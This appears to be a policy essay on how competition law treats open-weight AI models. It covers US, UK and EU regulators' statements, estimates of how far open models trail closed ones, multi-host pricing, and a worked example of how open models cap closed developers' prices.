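# Competition policy for open-weight AI models: telling beneficial competition from harmful competition

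## Open-weight models and the aims of competition law

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through a service controlled by its developer or by a host the developer has licensed. Competition regulators have mostly welcomed open-weight models because they lower prices and let new firms enter a market that a few developers might otherwise control. But developers can't recall weights once they are published, even if the model has dangerous abilities, and publishing them may push rival developers to move faster and test less. The policy question is whether any legal or practical test can distinguish competition that serves the public from competition that endangers it.

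### What a download gives the user

A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the company's listing on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. During training, the developer feeds the model trillions of fragments of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. After training, the weights are a file, and running that file to produce output, called inference, requires nothing more from the developer.

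*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) is the US government's fullest account of the consequences of publishing such a file. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote it for President Biden. NTIA explains that people who hold the weights can change the model. They can train it further on their own data, such as text in a language the developer neglected, shrink it by storing the weights less precisely, or merge it with another model. All of this costs far less than training a model from scratch. They can also run the model on their own machines or on machines rented from any cloud company, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send its records to the developer.

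People who download an open-weight model can also keep it. The developer cannot revoke access, and if Hugging Face deletes the file, people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. This permanence is valuable to businesses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, lists among the benefits a dependable base that the provider cannot alter or withdraw. According to the same analysis, the developer also cannot monitor misuse, ban a user or repair a weak safeguard, and users can train the safeguards away.

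People often call these models "open source", which is not quite accurate. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable instructions that let a programmer understand, change and rebuild the program. Weights are more like the finished program. To rebuild a model, an outsider would also need the training code and the data, or at least a precise account of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which defines the term, and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard requires. Some releases are fully open. A public consortium in Switzerland, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code together.

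Licences vary too. Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a database that separates open-weight models anyone may use freely from those whose licence restricts use. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that "open or closed" is the wrong question. They divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. They criticise NTIA for looking almost entirely at weights. The criticism is fair, but weights matter most for competition and misuse, because they are the part that lets a stranger run the model without asking the developer.

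### Where the model sits in the industry

Regulators often describe the AI industry as a stack of layers, each of which depends on the ones beneath it. Chips are at the bottom. Cloud companies form the next layer, filling data centres with chips and renting them out. Developers use that computing power to train models, which are the middle layer. The fourth layer is distribution, the phones, search engines, office software and online marketplaces through which a model reaches people. Applications, such as a coding assistant or a tool for searching case law, are at the top.

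A closed developer normally sells a model and the service of running it as one product. Publishing the weights lets other firms run the model too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes an example from July 2026. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers, yet it still planned to publish the weights within the following week. Any firm with spare machines could then offer Kimi K3 to the customers Moonshot was turning away. A release therefore creates competition in hosting, including against the developer itself, and gives every application maker an input that costs nothing to license.

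Open weights do much less for competition in the layers beneath the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any ordinary computer, so most of its users will have to rent machines. People who want to own their hardware have to use weaker models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. Some companies also work at several layers. Amazon rents out computing power, sells access to other developers' models and now publishes an open-weight model of its own. Free weights can increase demand for the services such a company sells.

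### What competition law protects

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, aims to protect rivalry between firms for the benefit of their customers. Authorities judge a market by its prices, product quality, choice and pace of innovation. They do not protect firms from losing to better rivals, and they generally do not ask whether a product is good for society. A price-fixing cartel of cigarette makers is as illegal as one of bakers, even though its higher prices would probably reduce smoking.

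The law gives authorities three main tools. Rules on agreements, in section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, forbid companies from agreeing with one another to restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements outright and weigh the effects of others. If the leading developers agreed not to publish the weights of their most capable models, these rules would apply even if the developers had a good reason. Rules on dominant firms, in section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the treaty, allow a company to be large but forbid it from using its power to shut rivals out, for instance by selling below cost until they leave and then raising prices. Merger control lets an authority block a purchase before any harm occurs if it predicts that the purchase would substantially lessen competition. This is the first tool that would apply if a chip maker wanted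 to buy a leading model developer.

A company that decides on its own to publish a model's weights has not made an agreement with a rival or bought another company, and the rules on dominance do not apply to it unless it is already dominant. A competition authority therefore has almost no ground to object to an ordinary release, and has good reason to welcome it because it tends to widen choice and lower prices.

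The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also has a consumer protection power. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against unfair methods of competition and, separately, against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In 1994 Congress defined "unfair" for the consumer protection power, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". It may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

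This is a cost-benefit test that weighs injury against benefits to competition, which the three main tools do not do. It can also cover harm to people who never dealt with the company. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of unfairness against a business whose website let users create cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it, and the victims included account holders who had never visited the site. The position of a developer whose model is misused by strangers looks a little similar, but no court has had to decide how far the comparison holds for a file that the developer gives away and no longer controls. The test mentions competition only as a benefit, so the statute leaves no obvious place for an argument that competition made the injury worse.

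### Costs that fall on bystanders

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a takeaway stays open until three in the morning. Its customers get a cheap late meal and the owner makes a profit, but the family upstairs loses sleep. The price of the food doesn't reflect the lost sleep because the family is not a party to the sale. If a second takeaway opens next door, the two cut their prices, sell more meals and stay open later. The market has then improved by the measures a competition authority uses, even though the family sleeps worse.

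The authority has not made a mistake here, because its tools measure something else. To work out which products compete with each other, agencies commonly ask whether a single seller of all of them could profitably raise the price by around 5 per cent. The answer depends on what buyers would do, so the family upstairs, who buy nothing, cannot affect it. Societies usually deal with this kind of harm by other means, such as licensing hours, noise limits, taxes or the right to sue.

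Open weights produce both positive and negative externalities. Researchers can study the model's inner workings without paying the developer, and AISI says that some of its safety research depends on access to weights. But a criminal can also use a downloaded model to harm people who have never heard of it, and their losses do not raise the model's price or reduce downloads. The size of this harm depends on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

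### How far open-weight models trail in late 2026

Both sides of this problem depend on how good the open-weight models are. As of December 2026, the most capable public models are closed and come from US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot's model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Chinese developers also make most of the best-liked open models on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn review.

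The distance between open-weight and closed models is usually expressed as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the current level of the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model scored 368. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

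Epoch AI takes an average instead. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because benchmark scores are noisy, it recalculated the scores many times on resampled data and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study that covered January 2023 to October 2025. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raised the lag from four months to six. That stricter rule is nearly the same as Raschka's, yet the two results differ by about three months. The choice of index and the dates covered must account for most of the difference.

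Government testers have found similar or longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December. It had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 on cyber-attack skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October.

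The shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests. The leading closed laboratories also withhold some of their best models, so public comparisons cannot include them. Three to six months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability on public tests, but the lag is likely longer on tasks that developers could not prepare their models for.

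A short lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones benefits buyers, because a model three months behind the best is a much closer substitute for it than one two years behind. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firms that replaced a more expensive closed model with GLM-5.3 gained from its release. Some Firefox users may have been harmed by it, but that harm would not appear in the prices and sales that a competition authority uses to judge the market.

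## What competition regulators have said about open weights

Competition officials in the US, the UK and the EU worry that a few companies will control AI because they control the chips, cloud computing and data it needs. Several authorities have welcomed open weights because a model that anyone can download reduces that control at one layer, the model itself. They have said much less about the harm people could do with such a model. US officials made their fullest statements within three weeks of one another in July 2024.

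### Consumer benefits and consumer harms at the FTC

On July 10, 2024, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published the post *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other developers build on. Jung (2024), in *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, quotes the post's main points. The staff expected open-weight models to enable innovation, drive competition, improve consumer choice and reduce costs. They added that some models run on a user's device instead of a company's servers, which helps privacy and security and makes the model easier to audit. They warned that lower costs and barriers also help people who want to use AI for "spam, scams, and other harmful uses".

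Low cost therefore counts both for and against open weights, because a shop answering customers' emails saves the same money as a gang writing convincing fake invoices. The staff didn't estimate how much either would gain, and their evidence for the benefits was a comparison with older software. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the competition chapter of the agency's 2024 report, quotes what is evidently the same sentence at greater length, including the claim that the history of open-source software offers "a vision of the value that could result" from open weights. An analogy was probably the best evidence anyone had in mid-2024, but this one is weakened by a difference in hardware, since most open-source software runs on an ordinary computer while the largest open-weight models need rented machines.

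Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, welcomed the post and argued that the FTC could deal with the harms through its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices. To use the unfairness power, the agency must show that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury, which is the comparison the staff left open. It must also identify a company and a practice. After a scam run on a downloaded model, the FTC may not know who the scammer is or have a good reason to blame the developer.

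Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, gave a fuller account two weeks after the post, in a talk to founders at Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups (Khan 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*). She argued that building a model takes skilled engineers, expensive computing power and data, and that a company that controls these can shut out smaller rivals. A published model lets a start-up avoid most of that expense and spend its money on its own product. It also protects the start-up from a closed developer that suddenly raises the price of access. Khan said open weights could free start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers".

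The claim about closed developers is stronger than the claim about cloud companies. A start-up that holds the weights can move them from one cloud company to another, which gives it some bargaining power, but if the model is large it still has to rent computing power from someone. Khan's evidence also came from older software. The main example was Linux, a free operating system that now runs systems at the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN. Khan conceded that open source does not translate neatly to AI, and gave no figures for open-weight models' effect on prices or the number of new firms.

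Khan added three cautions. A model's owner can use openness to attract developers and then restrict access once they depend on it. Licence terms can prevent users from competing in any meaningful way. Criminals can also misuse open models, such as by cloning voices to defraud people or making non-consensual sexual images, including of children. The first two are ordinary antitrust concerns about shutting out rivals, and Khan said enforcers were already watching for companies that switch from open to closed. On misuse, Khan offered no remedy beyond being "clear-eyed about the risks".

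Khan and the FTC staff named only harms to individuals, such as a pensioner who sends money to a cloned voice. Khan said of these harms, "This isn't speculation; we are seeing this happen right now." An agency that has to prove cases in court needs evidence of harm that is already happening. But if it counts only such harm, it will give no weight to a rare disaster, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, until after the first one.

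### NTIA's forecast

NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and is not a competition authority, but its competition chapter is more careful than the other 2024 documents. The chapter begins with the economics of information goods, such as television shows and books, which cost a lot to make and very little to copy. Markets for them tend to concentrate, because a successful company can spend more on its next product than its rivals can. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $100 million. NTIA estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone. By comparison, the US government had requested $2.6 billion over six years for a shared national research facility.

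NTIA was less hopeful than Khan about competition among developers of the most advanced models. It thought open weights were unlikely to change this competition much, since a free model does not give anyone the computing power to train a better one. It expected open weights to improve competition downstream, among companies that build applications. A start-up, for example, would no longer depend on a closed developer that might cut off its access if the two began to compete.

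NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look more diverse than it is. Hundreds of products might be on sale while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and employed most of the specialists. An open release can even strengthen a large company, which may win users early, set the technical standards and benefit from outsiders' free improvements. NTIA was similarly cautious about monoculture, in which many products rely on one or two models and therefore share their faults. A wider choice of models should reduce this problem, but it would return if everyone adopted the same open-weight model.

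NTIA based most of this on earlier research and on written comments from companies, campaign groups and academics, and it hedged its conclusions accordingly. Its forecast about the frontier has held up in that the most capable public models in December 2026 are still closed. But the best open-weight model now trails them by about three months, which makes it harder to say whether open-weight models have left competition at the frontier unchanged. That depends on how many buyers treat open and closed models as substitutes, and NTIA offered no data on this.

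The Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, had gathered similar opinions at a workshop with Stanford University in May 2024. *Promoting Competition in AI* summarises the guests' views, which it warns are not necessarily those of the department's Antitrust Division. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, called open source one of the best tools for preventing a new choke point in the industry. He compared a foundation model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a dialysis machine but can also guide a bomb. Governments regulate those products rather than the motor. On catastrophic misuse, Ng joked that of course people could use AI to create bioweapons, and that they could use an Excel spreadsheet too.

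The comparison with a motor works when an identifiable company builds the dangerous product, because a regulator can inspect that company, but it works less well when the builder is an anonymous criminal and the model already has the dangerous ability. David George of the venture capital firm a16z agreed with Ng that governments should regulate how people use models. He also thought that large companies' safety arguments were often attempts at regulatory capture, meaning attempts to shape the rules in their own favour. That may be true, but George's firm invests in start-ups, which benefit from free models and are hurt by rules that are expensive to follow.

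On a later panel, the law professor Ellen Goodman said that attempts to set standards for AI had so far failed to provide good measures of risk or capability, or good thresholds. An authority would need all of these to weigh danger against competition.

### A new government with the same preference

The Trump administration kept the preference for open weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models were valuable because "startups can use them flexibly without being dependent on a closed model provider". Khan had told the founders much the same a year earlier. The plan also argued on geopolitical grounds that open models could become global standards and that the US should want them to be American. It assigned the testing of advanced models for national security risks to CAISI, a Commerce Department body with no role in antitrust enforcement.

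In October 2025 Wired reported that the FTC had removed the July 2024 staff post from its website, along with other posts on AI from Khan's time as chair. The agency gave no public reason. It seems unlikely that the agency had changed its mind about open weights, since the White House had endorsed them three months earlier. The FTC may have been clearing out material from the previous leadership, although the text of Khan's speech is still on its website.

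The Justice Department also praised open models that autumn. Gail Slater, who then headed its Antitrust Division, told a Fordham University conference on September 18, 2025, that models developers can use with few or no restrictions are critical to a competitive market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). In *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Slater argues that a model is an input, like data or computing power, and that a free input removes a large barrier for small firms. Slater added that competition between models protects people from ideological bias, because a single dominant model could spread its biases to every product built on it.

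Slater added a condition that Khan had not. In Slater's view, a model is not truly open source if a single vendor maintains it, has undue influence over it and limits what others can do with it. On a strict reading, having a single vendor in control is enough to disqualify a model, so almost none of the leading open-weight models would qualify. Moonshot AI, for example, alone decides how to train the next Kimi model and what its licence will permit. Linux has many maintainers because many people can contribute code, whereas very few can afford to retrain a model with trillions of weights. On a looser reading, a single vendor is acceptable as long as it doesn't abuse its position. That condition would be easier to meet, but outsiders could only judge whether a vendor met it by watching its conduct for some time.

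In the same speech, Slater compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel. Regulation sets broad rules in advance for a whole industry, and large companies often lobby for such rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. Antitrust enforcers act against a particular company after it has broken the law. Slater's example was the Google Search case, in which a court had just ordered Google to share search data with rivals, including AI companies.

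That remedy was possible because Google still held the data and could hand it over. If a developer publishes a model that turns out to be dangerous, a court could make no comparable order, because the weights are already on other people's machines. Acting after the event is therefore a poor way to police irreversible releases, even though it is reasonable for policing companies that shut out rivals.

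Two days before the Fordham speech, Slater (2025) gave better historical evidence for opening up a technology in *Unleashing Innovation the American Way*. The talk described the US government's 1949 lawsuit against the telephone monopolist AT&T, which ended in 1956 with a settlement that made AT&T license its patents, including those on the transistor, to other firms. Companies such as Texas Instruments and Intel grew up in the following years, and Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore later credited the case with letting an independent chip industry get started. The talk did not deal with open-weight models, but the parallel is fairly close because in both cases outsiders gain the use of an expensive invention. Unlike developers of open-weight models, however, AT&T was acting under a court settlement, and a transistor patent gave its users little new power to harm other people.

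Slater left office in February 2026, after the White House asked for the resignation, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* (2026). In a later essay quoted in Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), Slater, writing as a private citizen, argued that AI could raise nearly every classic antitrust problem at once. Slater's example was a dominant cloud provider that favours its own AI products through lower prices, bundling or better access to computing power. Open weights offer little protection against this kind of favouritism.

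In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a safety inquiry that began in the summer. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These inquiries rest on the agency's consumer protection power over unfair or deceptive practices, not on antitrust law. Bologa describes a separate, AI-related antitrust investigation by the agency into whether the chip designer Arm is exploiting its control of essential processor designs while competing in data-centre chips.

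Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed models, so they can change a safeguard if the FTC objects to it. A developer of open-weight models could change it only in its next release.

### Europe, the UK and the OECD

European authorities have concentrated on the inputs to AI models and the products through which people use them. Karen Croxson of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told the 2024 workshop that powerful firms might restrict access to the inputs developers need. They might also use their position in products such as phones and office software to distort people's choice of model. Partnerships could make both problems worse, and Croxson's team had counted over 90 investments linking the biggest technology firms to model developers. *White House on open source AI*, a note from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, asks whether regulators with these concerns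 have underestimated how much open models can loosen powerful firms' hold on the market. NTIA would answer that open models help competition in applications but do little about chips or computing power.

Croxson also wanted developers to be transparent, so that people who choose a model can understand its risks and limits. This was the closest the CMA came to discussing safety at the workshop, and its concern was again for the customer. Transparency helps buyers avoid a bad product, but it doesn't protect people who are harmed by someone else's use of a model that works well.

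The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on generative AI in June 2024. Like the CMA, it focused on who controls the things a developer needs. Its main concerns were dependence on Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and on the software that goes with those chips; cloud companies that lock customers in; access to data; the hiring of whole teams from rivals; and large firms' stakes in start-ups.

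The EU has separate laws to address risk and market power. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, told the workshop that the EU designs laws "to address risks for the people or to open markets" that overly large companies have closed. The AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and the Digital Markets Act restrains the largest online platforms. The Commission enforces both, so it could in principle compare how much a release adds to competition with how much it adds to risk, but neither law requires it to do so.

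The authorities' most concrete action on open weights concerns Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would tie Hugging Face's users to Nvidia's chips, Bologa reports, and European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to rival hardware. Ten civil society organisations have asked for a full European investigation because they fear that Europe would replace its dependence on a few models with dependence on one company's chips.

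Hugging Face's small revenue makes it hard for the European Commission to review a purchase of the company. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have sales above €250 million in the EU, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million worldwide. An EU court is due to rule in December 2026 on whether the Commission was entitled to review Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, another company below the threshold. A test based on sales will tend to miss purchases of sites that matter a great deal to open-weight models but earn very little from them.

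The OECD, a research and policy organisation whose members are mostly rich countries, has the most data. Its 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The OECD's economists credit open-source development with lowering entry costs, putting pressure on incumbents' prices and reducing dependence on a few providers. They also warn that open source can create ecosystems and exclusive bundles that favour whoever moved first.

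These figures are much better evidence than an analogy with Linux. They show falling prices and more entrants, but they can't show how much of the change open weights caused, because they cover open and closed models together. The brief relies on other studies for that.

The OECD's analysis treats safety as a commercial problem. Its economists expect that worries about cybersecurity and safety could slow the adoption of AI, make it harder for customers to change supplier, and push them towards large companies that bundle AI with security products. The brief also lists selective access to the most capable models among the ways to shut out competitors. A developer may have an honest reason for restricting access, for instance if its model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Rivals are excluded either way, so an authority that looked only at exclusion could not tell whether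 the restriction was a precaution or an abuse.

### The exchange of September 2026

In September 2026 leading AI companies were asking for permission to slow down together, so officials had to deal more directly with the connection between competition and danger. On September 15 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree limits on AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The next day the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was friendlier to the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, reports that she promised to bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier".

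On September 17 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition mitigates the risks of AI. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations on safety before deciding whether they were a problem. Companies can send that information to the two US antitrust agencies, which have been seeking comments since February on new guidance for collaborations between competitors. By October, however, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration was calling large AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by incumbents to protect themselves from new rivals.

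The idea that competition mitigates risk is the closest any competition authority has come to a claim about AI safety, and it is plausible for some risks. If many companies supply AI, a fault in one model affects fewer people, which is NTIA's argument about monoculture. Having several suppliers also prevents one company from holding too much power and lets customers leave a supplier whose product proves unsafe.

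The argument is weakest for harm to bystanders, because such harm gives a model's own customers no reason to switch. More competition can also lead developers to release sooner and test less. The antitrust chief and von der Leyen may not disagree, since companies could still compete within a pace that public authorities set for everyone. But if the Commission accepted both views, it would still have to decide when an extra competitor makes AI safer and when it makes AI more dangerous.

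### Risks that no competition agency has claimed to weigh

The misuses that competition agencies have named are fraud, spam, voice cloning and nonconsensual sexual images. None has claimed to weigh the chance that a downloaded model will help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. None has said how much it should count against releasing a model that the developer can never withdraw it. On the pace of development, Ferguson and the US official who spoke on September 17 asked whether an agreement to slow down would be collusion, but did not offer to estimate the danger it might prevent.

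This is partly a division of labour. Competition agencies employ lawyers and economists, and governments have assigned bodies such as AISI and CAISI to test for dangerous abilities. AISI can measure how far an open-weight model lags in cyber-attack skills, while the FTC and the CMA can study the model's effect on prices, and neither side has a reason to do the other's work.

NTIA came closest to covering both competition and safety. Its 2024 report has a chapter on competition and another, *Public Safety*, on how irresponsible and malicious users could exploit published models. The two chapters don't share a unit of measurement, so a reader cannot weigh cheaper legal software against a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe. When it announced the report, NTIA (2024) embraced openness and called for active monitoring of the risks, which postponed the comparison until someone had the evidence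 to make it.

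## How open weights lower prices and help new firms enter

Competition is beneficial when it helps buyers and harms only the competing firms. If a baker loses customers to another who charges less, the customers pay less for bread and only the first baker is worse off. Regulators have endorsed open weights because they expect this kind of competition. Researchers now have data on prices and usage that the FTC and NTIA lacked in 2024.

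### Many companies selling the same model

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) report that only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered OpenAI's GPT-5 at the time. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was available from 16 companies. These companies, called hosts, didn't have to recover the cost of training the model, so each could cut its price almost to the cost of running it. Customers who found one host too expensive could buy the same model from another.

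In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted the hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from application makers to hundreds of models. The number rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the newcomers served open models. Hosts also changed their prices for open models more often, revising 5.5% of them in an average week, compared with 1.8% for closed models.

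Competition between hosts doesn't push every price down to running cost. In late 2025, 137 open models on OpenRouter had only one host, and 14 had ten or more. Prices for the same model also varied widely between hosts, partly because faster hosts charged more. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that raised its price by 1% lost only slightly more than 1% of its usage in the short run. If customers saw hosts as interchangeable, the host would have lost nearly all its usage. Customers probably respond more over several months, but the estimate suggests that many hosts can charge somewhat more than their costs.

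A licence can also limit the number of hosts. Amazon charges no fee for Ergo, the open-weight model it released on December 1, 2026. But a company whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell access to Ergo, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon can therefore decide which of its larger rivals may host the model.

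### How an open model limits the price of a closed one

A closed developer can charge more than the price of an open model if buyers think its model is better, but only by as much as the improvement is worth to them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law firm uses AI to check contracts. Running an open model costs $2 per contract, and competition between hosts keeps the price at $2. A closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the firm an extra $5 of a lawyer's time on each contract. The closed developer can charge at most $7, because above that price the firm would be better off with the open model. With no open model or other rival, the developer could charge almost as much as it costs the firm to check a contract by hand, which might be $40.

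Now suppose better open models come out and the closed model's advantage shrinks. If the closed model costs $3 per contract to run, the developer's position changes as follows.

| Extra value of the closed model to the buyer | Highest price the developer can charge | What remains after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| $3.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| $1.50 | $3.50 | $0.50 |
| $0.50 | $2.50 | a loss of $0.50 |

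In the last case, the developer would do better to give up the customer. The limit also depends on the cost of running the open model, so if that cost fell from $2 to $1, every price in the middle column would fall by $1. If switching cost the firm $1 per contract in new instructions and testing, those prices would rise by $1.

Competition from an open model may not lower a closed developer's price, because some buyers value quality more than others. Suppose checking a contract with the open model costs $2. One group of firms has 100 contracts to check and would pay up to $5 more per contract for the closed model. Another group also has 100 contracts but would pay only $1.50 more. If the developer charges $7, it sells only to the first group and earns $400 after running costs of $3 per contract. If it charges $3.50, it sells to both groups but earns only $100. It will therefore keep its price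 at $7, so the first group gets no discount, while the second group switches to the open model and pays $2 per contract.

Actual prices roughly follow this pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price while they were on sale, and that new versions usually cost about the same as the old ones, so buyers gained by getting a better model for the same money. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes a similar pattern on the company's AI Gateway, a service that lets software teams reach many models through one connection. Hosts charge by the token, a fragment of text that is typically a word or part of one. In July 2026 the average price per token on the gateway fell by 13.6%, entirely because customers moved to cheaper models. With June's mix of models, the average would have been about the same. Meanwhile,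 Anthropic's average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all the other developers.

Some closed models have become cheaper. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* lists cuts of 80% for one model and 20% for another, but gives no reason. Nagle and Yue think that cheap open models probably hold down closed models' prices, but they didn't test this. There is therefore stronger evidence that open weights save money for buyers who switch to them than for buyers who stay with closed models.

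### Changing suppliers and entering the market

Customers using an open model can change hosts and keep the same model, so their applications should work much as before. Leaving a closed developer means changing models, and instructions written for one model may work less well with another. Customers can also lose access to a closed model for reasons unrelated to price. In June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable on Vercel's gateway for three weeks.

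Vercel's customers change models often. Of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Demirer and colleagues found much less movement in data that ended in mid-2025. In any month, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. Buyers may have started changing models more often since then, but the two groups also differ, because Vercel's customers have chosen a service on which changing models takes one line of code.

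Khan pointed out that open weights also spare new companies most of the cost of training. Even a new developer can start by adapting someone else's weights. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed models from 75 developers of open models and 10 developers of closed ones. The number of closed developers had not changed since April.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found a similar spread among open models by analysing weekly downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share to Chinese companies, community groups and independent developers. The paper also warned that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models might be concentrating the market again. The download figures show entry, but not how many entrants make money. They also leave out application makers, which NTIA expected to benefit most.

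### What buyers pay and what they use

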